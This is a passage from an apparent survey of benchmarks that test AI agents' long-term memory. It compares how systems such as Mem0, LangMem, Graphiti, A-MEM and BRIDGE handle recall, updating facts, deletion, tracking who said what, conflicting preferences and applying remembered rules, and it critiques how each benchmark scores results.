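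Remembering to act later gets the least attention. BEAM's instruction-following questions check whether an answer respects a constraint the user set long before, such as telling the shopping agent to quote every price with delivery included. But the agent only has to apply the instruction when it answers a question. None of the five tests checks whether an agent would start doing something at the right moment without a prompt, which GoodAI's quotation test checks in a simple form.

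The lists also leave out things a user might want from a memory besides correct answers. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of whether an agent deletes facts on request, keeps private information from the wrong person and resists planted falsehoods. In the deletion test, the agent answers questions about a fact before and after the user requests its removal. The agent gets credit only if it knew the fact the first time, so it can't pass by never having learned it. Goel and colleagues found that systems that scored well on ordinary memory questions could do badly on the added tests.

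### Do scores on different abilities move together?

In some test batteries, systems that score well on one kind of remembering also tend to score well on another. Across the 16 search and memory systems that AMA-Bench compares on Qwen3-32B, the published scores for recall and state abstraction have a correlation of about 0.94. Across the 15 that MemoryAgentBench compares on GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between retrieval and learning is only about 0.44. The likely reason for the difference is that AMA-Bench's questions all require a written answer about one log, while finding a passage and learning a set of labels, as MemoryAgentBench requires, are quite different tasks. For example, HippoRAG-v2 improved GPT-4o-mini's retrieval score by 16 points but lowered its learning score by 13.

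Abilities also come apart within BEAM. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, collected scores by ability for three commercial memory systems on the 10-million-token conversations and added those of their own system, Scroll, which keeps the full history and has the model write code to search it. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Ability | Scroll | Exabase M-1 | Hindsight | Mem0 |
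|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 75.0 | 66.3 | 51.2 | 56.2 |
| Multi-session reasoning | 21.9 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 26.1 |
| Event ordering | 64.1 | 67.5 | 61.6 | 20.2 |
| Summarisation | 70.5 | 91.9 | 78.2 | 46.9 |
| Instruction following | 97.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| Abstention | 85.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| Overall, all ten abilities | 73.1 | 68.0 | 64.1 | 48.6 |

Mem0 had the lowest overall score but the highest on multi-session reasoning. The systems used different models, and with only 20 questions per ability, many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The gap between 20.2 and 67.5 on event ordering is much harder to dismiss.

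Scores for the same ability can differ widely between benchmarks. Scroll scored 88.0% on multi-session questions in the shorter-history version of LongMemEval, but 21.9 on BEAM's multi-session questions. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the BEAM failures to overly narrow searches, which made Scroll count too few items, rather than to lost records.

Rankings on one test don't reliably carry over to another either. *MemDerive* (2026) tests whether an agent can derive answers from several changing pieces of data. On LongMemEval, Mem0 beat BM25 keyword search by 84.0% to 78.6%. On MemDerive's questions, BM25 scored 58.3%, while the four memory systems scored between 30.4% and 48.3%.

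### Which batteries are close to their ceiling?

LongMemEval with the 115,000-token history is nearly saturated. The highest score that Lin and colleagues found as of 15 August 2026 was 96.4%, by Exabase M-1. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% and calls the benchmark "near-saturated". With 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is about two points either way, so the benchmark can barely separate the leading systems. Scores on easy recall approached the maximum first. Scroll got between 98.6% and 100% on questions about a single session, and most of its errors were on multi-session and temporal questions.

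This ceiling applies to strong models. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) used Qwen-3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the best scores on the same battery were 58.0% and 66.6%. The longer LongMemEval history also leaves more room for improvement. Scroll scored 89.6% on it overall and 81.2% on its multi-session questions.

Systems still have plenty of room to improve on BEAM at 10 million tokens overall, but little room in instruction following. The best published score in August 2026 was Scroll's 73.1, while LIGHT had reached 26.6 a year earlier. Developers chose their own models and judges for most of these results. Scores from a shared evaluation are lower. *Mnemon* (2026) cites a range of 43.3 to 59.8 for 11 systems retested by OmniMemEval, a separate project. It reports 51.2 for its own system, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the answers.

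The best result on LongMemEval-V2 is 72.5%, about 17 points below Codex's score when it was given the right records. The top scores in the MemoryAgentBench and AMA-Bench papers are 60.6 for GPT-5-mini and 72.3% for GPT-5.2. Both models are now at least a year old, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

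## How can a test show whether an agent updates what it remembers?

When a user mentions having moved from Mill Lane to Station Road, an agent should update the address it remembers. It should then keep Station Road even if an old invoice turns up with the Mill Lane address, or a neighbour writes that the user has probably gone to Leeds. Updating too readily can do as much harm as failing to update. One memory system that Spencer tested stored a permanent allergy in a slot for the user's current health, then replaced it with a cold when the user caught one.

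A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an agent revises its memory too readily or too rarely. Suppose half of a test's questions follow a real change and half follow a false report. An agent that believes whatever it heard last gets 50%, and so does an agent that never revises anything.

### Genuine changes and false alarms

MemProbe, which Ding and Wu published in September 2026, scores the two cases separately. Its main suite has 56 episodes, with 1,246 sessions and 224 questions. In the encoding stage, the agent learns a fact, such as who owns a project. The perturbation stage then challenges that fact. The project may really have changed hands, or a teammate may just be helping out for a while. In the probing stage, the tester asks what is true now, what was true before, whether anything changed, who said so and how the change came about. Unrelated chats and misleading near-matches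 fill the gaps, so a simple rule that repeats the most recent value scored only 18.8%.

Ding and Wu took four kinds of challenge from research on human memory:

| Paradigm | Finding in people | What the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Two associations with the same cue compete | A genuine update, then a similar-looking distractor |
| Misinformation | Misleading details from a trusted source can distort the memory of an event | A conflicting value from the user, a tool, an outdated record or the assistant's own error |
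| Strength of prior support | Well-rehearsed memories resist disruption | A challenge to a fact with weak or strong earlier support |
| Recall before new evidence | Recalling a settled memory can briefly make it changeable | A reminder of the old fact, followed by reliable or unreliable evidence against it |

An agent shouldn't always favor the fact it has heard most often. If a user gave the Mill Lane address a dozen times before moving, one clear statement about Station Road should still replace it. Reminding the agent of the old address may help it compare that address with new evidence, but shouldn't make it accept a guess.

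About half the questions come from episodes in which the agent should accept an update, and the rest from episodes in which it should keep what it has. Ding and Wu call accuracy on these two groups plasticity and stability:

$$\text{Plasticity} = \frac{\text{correct answers in update episodes}}{\text{all questions in update episodes}}$$

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\text{correct answers in preserve episodes}}{\text{all questions in preserve episodes}}$$

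$$\text{SP-Balance} = \frac{2 \times \text{Plasticity} \times \text{Stability}}{\text{Plasticity} + \text{Stability}}$$

SP-Balance is the harmonic mean of plasticity and stability, so it penalises a gap between the two scores. An agent with a plasticity of 0.9 and a stability of 0.5 gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.64, while an agent with 0.7 on both gets 0.70. The ordinary average is 0.70 for both agents.

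Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers for every memory system, using what that system returned. The last three columns cover questions about earlier values, sources and the order of events. All figures are percentages.

| System | Overall | Plasticity | Stability | SP-Balance | Earlier value | Source | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 88.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 88.3 | 100 | 64.5 | 68 |
| Cognee | 81.7 | 75.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 96 | 64.5 | 73 |
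| LangMem | 65.2 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 68 | 46.8 | 41 |
| Graphiti (Zep) | 62.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 96 | 41.9 | 45 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 89 | 33.9 | 55 |
| Mem0 | 41.5 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 37.5 | 71 | 17.7 | 36 |

With the whole episode in its context window, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8%, so A-MEM lost almost nothing.

SP-Balance ranks these systems in the same order as overall accuracy because most of them did only slightly better on either real changes or false alarms than on the other. The separate scores are more informative. Cognee handled false alarms better than real changes, while A-MEM did slightly better on real changes. LangMem and Graphiti had nearly the same overall accuracy, but LangMem gave the current value more often (80.4% against 66.1%), and Graphiti gave the previous value more often (96.4% against 67.9%). Ding and Wu report statistical support only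 for the gap in previous values. If that gap holds up elsewhere, Graphiti would be the better choice for recalling previous values.

Every system did poorly on questions about sources. For each wrong answer to these questions, Ding and Wu checked whether the retrieved memory still contained the source. In six to nine cases per system, the source was there but the model missed it. The number of cases in which the source was no longer in memory ranged from one for Cognee to 20 for Mem0.

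In twelve episodes, the reason for a change and the new value appear in different sessions. A user might mention a removal van in one session and a new street in another. With plain search, the model gave the right current value in only one episode, but it got 11 right when it was given the relevant sessions.

The suite is too small to rank systems with similar scores. LangMem's overall accuracy has a 95% interval of 57.6 to 72.3%, and each paradigm has only 14 episodes. Systems that did well in one paradigm also did well in the others, with correlations of at least 0.85, so the four paradigm scores mostly measure the same general competence. The plasticity score also measures more than updating, since an agent that accepts a new address but forgets who supplied it loses points. Ding and Wu built a second suite of 40 episodes with different facts and a different answering model. A-MEM again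 came first and Mem0 last, but MemoryOS rose from fifth to third.

### Picking the newer fact from a long list

FactConsolidation, the updating task in MemoryAgentBench, tests only whether an agent will change what it remembers. Hu and colleagues took pairs of contradictory statements from MQuAKE, an earlier dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. The first statement in each pair is true, and the second is a false rewrite of it. The agent receives a long numbered list of these facts, with instructions to prefer the newer ones, which have larger numbers. Single-hop questions require one fact, such as the country where a tool was created. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts, for example to find where somebody's spouse died.

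In 2025 tests on lists of 262,000 tokens, Zep correctly answered 7% of the single-hop questions and 3% of the multi-hop ones, and Mem0 answered 18% and 2%. Keyword search with the same answering model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, scored 48% and 3%. GPT-5-mini did best, scoring 78% and 28% by reading the list directly.

Factors other than updating also affect these scores. To save money, Hu and colleagues fed Zep and Mem0 the list in pieces of 4,096 tokens, while most other systems got 512 at a time, so each write had to process eight times as much text. The correct answers are also false in the real world, and a model may answer from its training instead. The questions are answerable, since o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, got 100% and 80% on a 6,000-token list. At 32,000 tokens, it got 61% and 14%.

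Later work has largely solved the single-hop questions on short lists. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), all six systems scored 100% on them at both 6,000 and 32,000 tokens. On multi-hop questions, they scored 28 to 37% at 6,000 tokens and 17 to 19% at 32,000. The researchers did not test the longer lists. They argue that the task measures whether a system can retrieve the newer fact, not whether it can remove the older one.

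Removing older facts can make an agent's answers worse. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a filter that groups statements about the same thing and drops the outdated ones. The filter improved results on single-hop questions but at first worsened them on multi-hop ones. GPT-4o-mini identified both of the necessary groups for only 34 of 100 multi-hop questions, mostly because it put different relationships in the same group. Keeping only the newest statement in a mixed group can discard facts that are still true. RD-Forget, the system in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), instead marks older versions as inactive and can still retrieve them when needed. With Kimi as the model, it scored 59% on fact consolidation, against 41% and 45% for two other methods.

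In FactConsolidation, the newest statement always counts as correct, so an agent could score well by believing whatever it heard last. A high score therefore doesn't show how the agent would treat the neighbour's guess about Leeds.

### Answers that mix old and new

An agent asked for the user's address might reply, "9 Station Road, or possibly 14 Mill Lane." A scorer that checks only for the right address would accept this. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that penalises such answers. It simulates ten people's conversations over a week, a month or a quarter, averaging 1,991 sessions per person in the quarterly version. A program records what is true after every session. Each question has presence criteria for what the answer must include and absence criteria for outdated information it must leave out. Three language models vote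 on whether the answer meets each criterion.

The score is called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA):

$$\text{FAMA} = \max\big(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda(1 - \text{FAA})\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

MPA and FAA are the shares of presence and absence criteria, respectively, that the answer meets, and the *N*s are the numbers of each kind of criterion. If the address question has one of each, λ is 0.5. "9 Station Road" then scores 1, the answer with both addresses scores 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, and "14 Mill Lane" scores 0.

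Uddin and colleagues tested six memory agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The combined score for recalling, reasoning and recommending has a maximum of 300. On that scale, the average penalty for outdated information rose from 18.2 points in the weekly histories to 29.5 in the quarterly ones. The penalty also changed the ranking in the monthly histories. On presence alone, MemoryOS (112.8) and A-Mem (112.0) beat Nemori (105.4). After the penalty, Nemori (90.0) led MemoryOS (84.4) and A-Mem (82.5).

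The penalty is only meaningful alongside the presence score, because a small penalty can also mean that an agent has lost both old and new information. Mem0 had the smallest quarterly penalty of the six agents, 12.3 points, but also the lowest presence score. For language models reading the history directly, without extra reasoning, the average penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points as the histories grew longer than the models' context windows.

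In a sample of 25 failed recommendations, 16 failed because the agent used outdated preferences. For example, one user had moved on from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography. In a sample of 25 reasoning failures, all occurred because the agent retrieved only some of the necessary facts.

Penalising old information can lower the score of a good answer that mentions an old fact, such as "You moved from Mill Lane to Station Road", depending on how the judges read the criteria. Lin designed MELT on the principle that a correction should make the new fact current but keep the old one as history, so it tests recall of both what is true now and what was true earlier. In Lin's preliminary runs, ShisaD passed every correction case but only 23.5% of the cases about what was true at a given time.

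### Why silence doesn't prove deletion

Sometimes the user wants the agent to delete a fact. An agent that no longer answers questions about the fact may have deleted it, or may only have failed to find it this time.

*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using 456 invented secrets in long conversations. In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. Deleting the message that states this leaves other messages about who was hired, who owns the firm and who is married to whom. The secret can still be inferred by combining these messages, though no single one reveals it.

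The researchers asked about each secret in two ways. Native recovery is how often the model answers correctly through the system's own search. Residual recovery is how often the same model answers correctly when it receives all the surviving evidence directly. The share of recoverable secrets that ordinary questioning misses is approximately:

$$\text{Hidden-risk share} = \frac{\text{Residual} - \text{Native}}{\text{Residual}}$$

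Across five memory designs and four models, deleting the original statement and everything derived from it left residual recovery at 85 to 99%. A model then chose ten more messages to delete from the 20 that a search returned. Residual recovery was still 39 to 76%, although deleting five well-chosen messages would have been enough for any secret. The search had found only about half of the evidence. With the model Qwen and a plain searchable store of messages, native recovery ended at 7.5% and residual recovery at 41.4%, so questioning the agent missed about 82% of the recoverable secrets. Evidence that is hard to find when deleting is often hard to find when answering too, which makes the deletion look more successful than it was.

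A tester who recovers a secret still has to rule out guessing. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had received a secret code and then deleted the record with a twin that had never received it. One direct question recovered the code from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in 68% of 200 cases and 64% of another 200. The twin never produced it. The code had survived in a summary. The researchers made the summaries by copying records word for word, so these figures show that deleted information can survive this way, not how often it typically does. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery to zero, but this required a complete log of each summary's sources.

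Scoring can also hide a leak. In one condition, Phi-3, another 2024 model, revealed the code in 78 of 104 replies but officially scored zero because the scoring program couldn't read the requested answer format.

Deleted text can remain in places that a conversation with the agent is unlikely to reveal. According to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. Backups and unused database pages can also preserve deleted text. If the agent reveals a deleted secret, the deletion failed, but confirming that a deletion succeeded requires inspecting the storage.

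### Keeping track of who said what

An agent that reads email will come across claims its user never made. Spencer, whose conversations and emails start from a list of dated facts, planted one unsupported third-party claim for each of 14 fictional users and asked about each claim three times. The claims included the kind of payment demand a scammer might send.

Two of the memory setups never repeated a planted claim as fact in 42 attempts. One was a graph that stores third-party statements as claims linked to whoever made them. The other was the raw transcript, which still showed that the claim came from a received email. Two setups that condense information into notes each failed on two of the 14 claims. Condensing can turn "this company says the user owes money" into "the user owes money", and the model that later reads the note can't tell that the statement came from the company. MemProbe's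 results on sources suggest that this kind of loss is common.

Spencer's comparison is too small to establish that one design is safer. Two failures against none among 14 claims could easily be chance, and a system with no failures in 14 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 19%. The setups also differed in how they searched and presented information. A separate trial used six emails of increasing plausibility. The graph again produced no false assertions, while a store without source links let through three (a subscription charge, an invoice and a message impersonating a contact) but not an absurd lottery win. Labelling a claim "unconfirmed" didn't stop the model from repeating it.

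An agent that distrusts everyone except the user would also doubt true information from other people, as the model that checked Spencer's questions did. An agent should be able to pass on a relative's message about a new restaurant booking and say who sent it.

### Conflicts with no single right answer

Suppose the user always orders strong coffee for the office and decaf for home, and then writes, "Please order some more coffee." Both preferences are current and both come from the user, so the agent can't decide which coffee to order by checking which preference is newer or comes from a more reliable source.

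*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases. In 193 of them, a preference depends on a context that the request leaves out. In 121, the user's behaviour keeps changing back and forth, as when somebody repeatedly starts and abandons an exercise routine. In the other 227, sources disagree and nothing establishes which has authority. For example, a written policy on insurance claims may conflict with a verbally agreed exception.

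There is no correct answer to match, so two language models grade each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the stored memories. Human graders agreed within one point on 85.8% of scores, which is fairly loose agreement on a five-point scale.

The best of five models scored below 15 out of 20, even with all the relevant memories supplied. Every model scored lowest on asking for missing information. On changeable behaviour, the models averaged about 3.5 for faithfulness but less than 0.7 for asking. They described the user's history accurately but then gave advice as if the current habit would last.

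Memory systems often lose one side of a conflict before it reaches the model. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. If the shopping agent has stored only the office order, the model receives no sign of a conflict, so the agent will buy strong coffee without asking.

Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules, such as trusting the latest statement, the majority or a preferred type of source. These did poorly, partly because the researchers chose cases that no such rule could settle and used a scale that rewards caution. In a more flexible method, the model decides whether to commit, give a conditional answer, ask, verify, wait or try something reversible before it writes its response. This method improved Claude Sonnet 5's handling of conflicts but made little overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

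## How can a test show whether an agent uses what it remembers?

An agent that can state the user's address may still fail to use it when the user orders coffee. When asked about the past, the agent can tell that it needs its memory and roughly what to look for, but an ordinary request may not make either clear. A search for text similar to the coffee order would probably return earlier coffee orders and miss a relevant complaint about a kettle.

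To test whether an agent uses its memory, researchers write requests that depend on earlier conversations and score what the agent does. Some requests make it clear that the agent needs to look back. If the user asks for "the refund we agreed", the agent can tell that the amount is somewhere in the history. Others contain no such hint, as when a user who once mentioned that a colleague at the office is allergic to nuts orders biscuits for a meeting there.

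### Scoring the action instead of the answer

In MERIT, the benchmark of customer support, IT and personal assistant tasks by Mishra and Mishra, the agent works with a small database that its tools can read and change. A program judges each task by the final state of that database, so an agent that states the agreed refund but never pays it gets no credit. Leak checks and change-only scoring rule out most ways of passing without memory. The sessions in a series, called episodes, are of up to four kinds:

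- **Plant:** the user establishes a fact for later use, such as the amount of a refund.
- **Update:** the user revises the fact. Only some series include this.
- **Probe:** the user asks for something that requires the fact, without repeating it.
- **Independent:** the user sets a task that needs no history.

Easy probes need one fact and medium probes need several. Hard probes need a fact that has changed, and only the latest value counts.

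Mishra and Mishra compared an agent that had no memory to agents with one of five kinds: the full transcript of earlier sessions, similarity search, a running summary, a store of facts in which new values overwrite old ones, and the fact store combined with search. They built a plain version of each instead of testing commercial products, to keep the agent, the tools and the other instructions the same. They scored 23,440 episodes for $42.57. The first 9,940 were a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini. The rest used that model, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025.

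In the pilot, agents without memory completed 83 to 100% of the independent tasks, so they could do this kind of work, but they failed every task that depended on an earlier session. Agents with memory completed 55 to 100% of the easy dependent tasks, depending on the kind of memory and the type of work.

The kinds of memory differed more on facts that had changed. The table shows the percentage of hard tasks completed in the main experiment for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order.

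| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 90 / 95 / 30 | 70 / 45 / 60 | 70 / 38 / 37 |
| Running summary | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 100 | 98 / 80 / 100 |
| Fact store | 100 / 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 93 / 90 / 90 |

With the full transcript, all three models completed every one of these tasks. The transcript shows which value came last, and the summary and fact store usually keep only the latest. Similarity search returned old and new values side by side, with no dates to tell them apart. Adding dates might fix much of this problem. Combining search with the fact store did worse than the fact store alone in all three types of work, because search brought back values that the store had overwritten.

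Search scores also varied widely between runs. With search, GPT-4.1 mini completed 45%, 90% and 75% of the hard customer support tasks across three random seeds, so a single run could have made search look either very poor or nearly as good as the fact store. In a later check on those tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, search reached 75%, while the summary and the fact store both reached 100%.

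How an approach was implemented could change the conclusion about it. In the first half of the pilot, the "summary" only cut the text short, and agents using it completed 0%, 15% and 0% of the hard tasks in the three types of work. When a language model wrote the summary, they completed 100%, 70% and 100%. But on IT tasks that needed several facts, success with the fact store fell from 100% to 40% when a language model replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts, because the model missed technical details that the rules had caught. Better search improved results on changed facts by 10 to 25 percentage points, but they were still poor.

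Mishra and Mishra also calculated what each kind of memory achieved for its cost:

$$\text{Cost-adjusted benefit} = \frac{S_{\text{memory}} - S_{\text{none}}}{C_{\text{memory}} - C_{\text{none}}}$$

*S* is the success rate on dependent tasks and *C* is the cost per episode. On easy customer support tasks, the fact store raised success from 0 to 100% and cost from $0.00046 to $0.00066. That is roughly 5,000 extra completed tasks per extra dollar. The most economical memory in each type of work achieved 2.7 to 3.9 times as much per dollar as the full transcript. These histories were only a few sessions long, and the transcript's disadvantage would probably grow with longer histories.

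### Requests with the details left out

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses requests whose gaps are less obvious than a missing refund amount. The researchers started with a complete tool call, such as a flight booking, whose values all came from the user's history. A language model then wrote a request that left those values out, something like "book that flight". Another model tried to reconstruct the call from only the request and the tool's documentation, and the researchers kept the requests on which it failed. This produced 400 tasks. Human experts checked 200 and judged that 91.3% really needed memory.

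The score is the F1 of the values in the tool call:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is the share of the agent's values that are correct, and *R* is the share of the required values that the agent got right. In a comparison of retrieval methods, the agent scored 10.0 out of 100 with no retrieval, 30.7 with the best method, and 53.8 when given exactly the right evidence. All the tests used Qwen2.5 models from 2024.

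Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but their figures only partly support this. Giving the agent perfect evidence raised its score by 23 points and still left it 46 points short of a perfect score, so it lost more points after receiving the evidence than it had lost from failing to retrieve it. Some of the remaining loss may come from errors in the answer key. A language model had sorted contradictory facts into a consistent history, and experts approved only 86.7% of the 150 cases they checked.

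The agents did worst on values that the user had never mentioned, where they should have used the tool's default setting. They often invented a plausible value instead, sometimes taking it from an unrelated part of the history. The shopping agent would make this mistake if it added gift wrapping to the coffee because the user had once requested it for a birthday present. A test that rewards only the use of memory would miss this error.

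In their main comparison of memory systems, Shen and colleagues told the agent which tool to use. In a separate test, the agent had to choose from five similar tools. It picked the right tool 70% of the time and got the entire call right 14% of the time. The test did not run these calls, so the agent could not notice and correct its errors.

### Tasks that build on earlier tasks

On a longer job, an agent has to remember the results of its own work as well as what the user said. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, introduced MemoryArena, in which each task is a chain of smaller ones. Every link takes place in a separate session, and information from earlier sessions reaches the agent only through its memory. There are 701 chains in four settings:

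- **Shopping (150 chains).** The agent buys six products that must suit one another. After buying a gel cleanser, it has to choose a toner that goes with gel.
- **Group travel (270).** One person's trip is already planned, and five to eight others join one at a time. A newcomer might want a better-rated hotel than Rebecca's, or dinner with her on the second day.
- **Web search (221).** Each session adds one more condition to the description of a person or thing the agent must identify.
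- **Formal reasoning (40 in mathematics, 20 in physics).** Experts split long derivations from research papers into steps that rely on earlier results.

A shopping or travel chain counts as a success only if every part is right. In search and formal reasoning, only the last answer has to be right. The table shows the percentage of chains GPT-5-mini completed with different kinds of memory.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics | Physics |
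|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Similarity search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 |

Memory systems helped most in web search, where a chain produces over 120,000 tokens on average. In the other settings, no memory system clearly beat putting the full history in the context window. One physics chain changes a score by five percentage points, so most of the gaps in the physics column are small.

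The zeros partly reflect the strict scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the full history in its window, satisfied 89% of the individual travel requirements, but it got 20% of the travellers' plans entirely right and completed no groups. In shopping, GPT-5-mini with the full history made 58% of the purchases correctly but completed only 1% of the chains. If the purchases were independent, that accuracy would complete about 0.58⁶, or 4%, of the chains.

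Partial scores need a baseline too. Each purchase offers five options, so an agent that got the first purchase right and chose at random after that would get about a third of its purchases right. The main results don't include a run without history, which would have shown how well the agents could do through luck and general competence. Such a run would be especially useful for web search, because the final request repeats the entire original question. He and colleagues removed the questions that an agent could answer in a single attempt, but an agent without memory might still answer some of the others.

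In their abstract, He and colleagues claim more broadly that agents with nearly perfect results on benchmarks like LoCoMo perform poorly in MemoryArena. They show the poor performance, but they give no LoCoMo scores for the agents they tested. High scores can't be assumed, because ordinary search reached only 74% in the audit by Yu and colleagues, even after they corrected the marking. The two benchmarks also count success differently. An agent that answers 90% of single questions correctly would complete only 53% of six-part chains if it were equally good at each part. The claim may well be true, but checking it would require running the same agents on both benchmarks and comparing their scores on individual steps.

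### Rules and habits the request never mentions

The nut allergy is the hardest kind of case because the order for biscuits looks complete without it. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests around such requests, along with a deliberately simple memory system called BRIDGE. They wanted to know whether elaborate memory systems recall information better than simple ones, and whether they use it better.

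BRIDGE cuts the history into blocks, usually one per session and never more than about 2,000 tokens. A language model writes a note on each block, with the ten previous notes in view, and the system stores both the note and the original text. When a request arrives, BRIDGE ranks the blocks once by similarity of meaning and once by keywords, and combines the ranks:

$$\text{score}(B) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{meaning}}(B)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keywords}}(B)}$$

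A block that comes second in both rankings scores 2/62 (0.0323), narrowly beating one that comes first and fourth, which scores 1/61 + 1/64 (0.0320). The reader model receives the ten highest-scoring blocks in chronological order, three as original text and seven as notes. Without the chronological order, accuracy on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts fell by 7.7 percentage points.

This simple design kept up with much more complicated systems on recall:

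- On the shorter LongMemEval histories, with the 2024 model GPT-4o as reader, it came within 1.4 points of the best earlier system, which had scored 86.0%.
- On BEAM's shortest conversations, it scored 0.370 against 0.345 for LIGHT. Without event ordering, where the scoring methods differed, it scored 0.360 against 0.375.
- On EverMemBench, which uses group conversations of about a million tokens, it beat the best published memory system by about six points with each of two readers.

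Liu and colleagues' conclusion that these benchmarks cannot distinguish between memory designs is too strong, because BRIDGE's lead on EverMemBench was larger than its margin of error, and memory systems have differed widely on BEAM's longest conversations. The comparison scores also came from reports by other teams, who used different prompts and retrieved different amounts of text. But the results show that a system can score about as well as the best published ones on these tests without a graph or a special mechanism for replacing old facts.

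To test whether an agent uses what it remembers, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios for each of five kinds of probe. Most of the scenarios concern software. An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests, and rate limiting caps how many requests the program accepts from one sender.

| Probe | In the history | The request | To pass, the agent must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | A passing remark that every public endpoint needs rate limiting | Add an endpoint for password resets | Limit the rate |
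| Stated ban | A passing remark that the team has banned `eval()`, which runs any text as code | Calculate formulas that users type in | Avoid `eval()` |
| Demonstrated style | Code that follows the same unstated conventions each time | Write more code of that kind | Follow the conventions |
| Demonstrated procedure | Four past incidents handled with the same steps | List the steps for a new incident | Give those steps |
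| Rule over several turns | The same histories as for stated rules | A task, then four follow-up messages | Keep applying the rule |

The requests contain few clues about what the agent should remember. A language model that saw only the request guessed whether it called for a stated rule or a demonstrated pattern, and was right 49 to 61% of the time. Always guessing "rule" would have been right 60% of the time. An audit of the 40 scenarios with a stated rule or ban found two requests that named the subject of the rule and three other sessions that revealed a rule.

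GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, wrote the responses for all four memory systems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them. The last column shows the results for GPT-5 when it read the full history. All figures are percentages.

| Probe | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | GPT-5, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | 40 | 80 | 70 | 35 | 90 |
| Stated ban | 75 | 90 | 65 | 55 | 95 |
| Demonstrated style | 46 | 47 | 76 | 81 | 95 |
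| Demonstrated procedure | 50 | 55 | 49 | 88 | 84 |
| Rule over several turns | 55 | 75 | 70 | 40 | 95 |

LangMem did best on stated rules and BRIDGE on demonstrated patterns. LangMem stores individual facts with labels such as "project constraint", so a rule stated in one sentence gets its own entry. LangMem has much less to extract from a procedure that nobody described. BRIDGE's notes cover whole sessions, so they preserve the order in which someone did things, but a rule is only one phrase among many in those notes.

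The difference on stated rules is more reliable than the one on demonstrated procedures. On stated rules, LangMem averaged 79% over four runs and BRIDGE 43%, and LangMem's lead stayed at 35 points or more when other models judged the responses. On demonstrated procedures, BRIDGE's lead over the next-best system shrank from 33 points to 16 with GPT-5 as judge, and to 4 with GPT-4.1 mini, which passed nearly every response.

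LangMem's advantage also depended on how much else it had stored. When Liu and colleagues extended the histories from 10 sessions to 24 and filled them with topics close to the rule, its score on stated rules dropped from 83% to 43%, about the same as BRIDGE's 44%.

The comparison doesn't include an agent without memory, so the scores probably include some successes that didn't depend on memory. A competent programmer might limit the rate of password resets without a rule requiring it, and many would avoid `eval()`. This doesn't explain the gaps between systems, since they all used the same model to write the response.

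A larger gap in the design is that the remembered rule or pattern applies in every probe. An agent that forced every rule it knew into every response would do very well, though its users would soon get tired of it. To detect this, the test would need matching requests where the rule doesn't apply. In the nut allergy case, the user could ask for biscuits for their own home.

### Information the agent has but doesn't act on

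BRIDGE scored 35% on stated rules, although Liu and colleagues checked all 20 scenarios and found that it had retrieved the block containing the rule every time. In 12 of the 13 failures, the model's context included the user's original words. In the other, the password-reset scenario, the model had only the note, and it ended an otherwise good answer by suggesting that the team consider rate limiting. BRIDGE would have received a perfect score on a test of retrieval alone.

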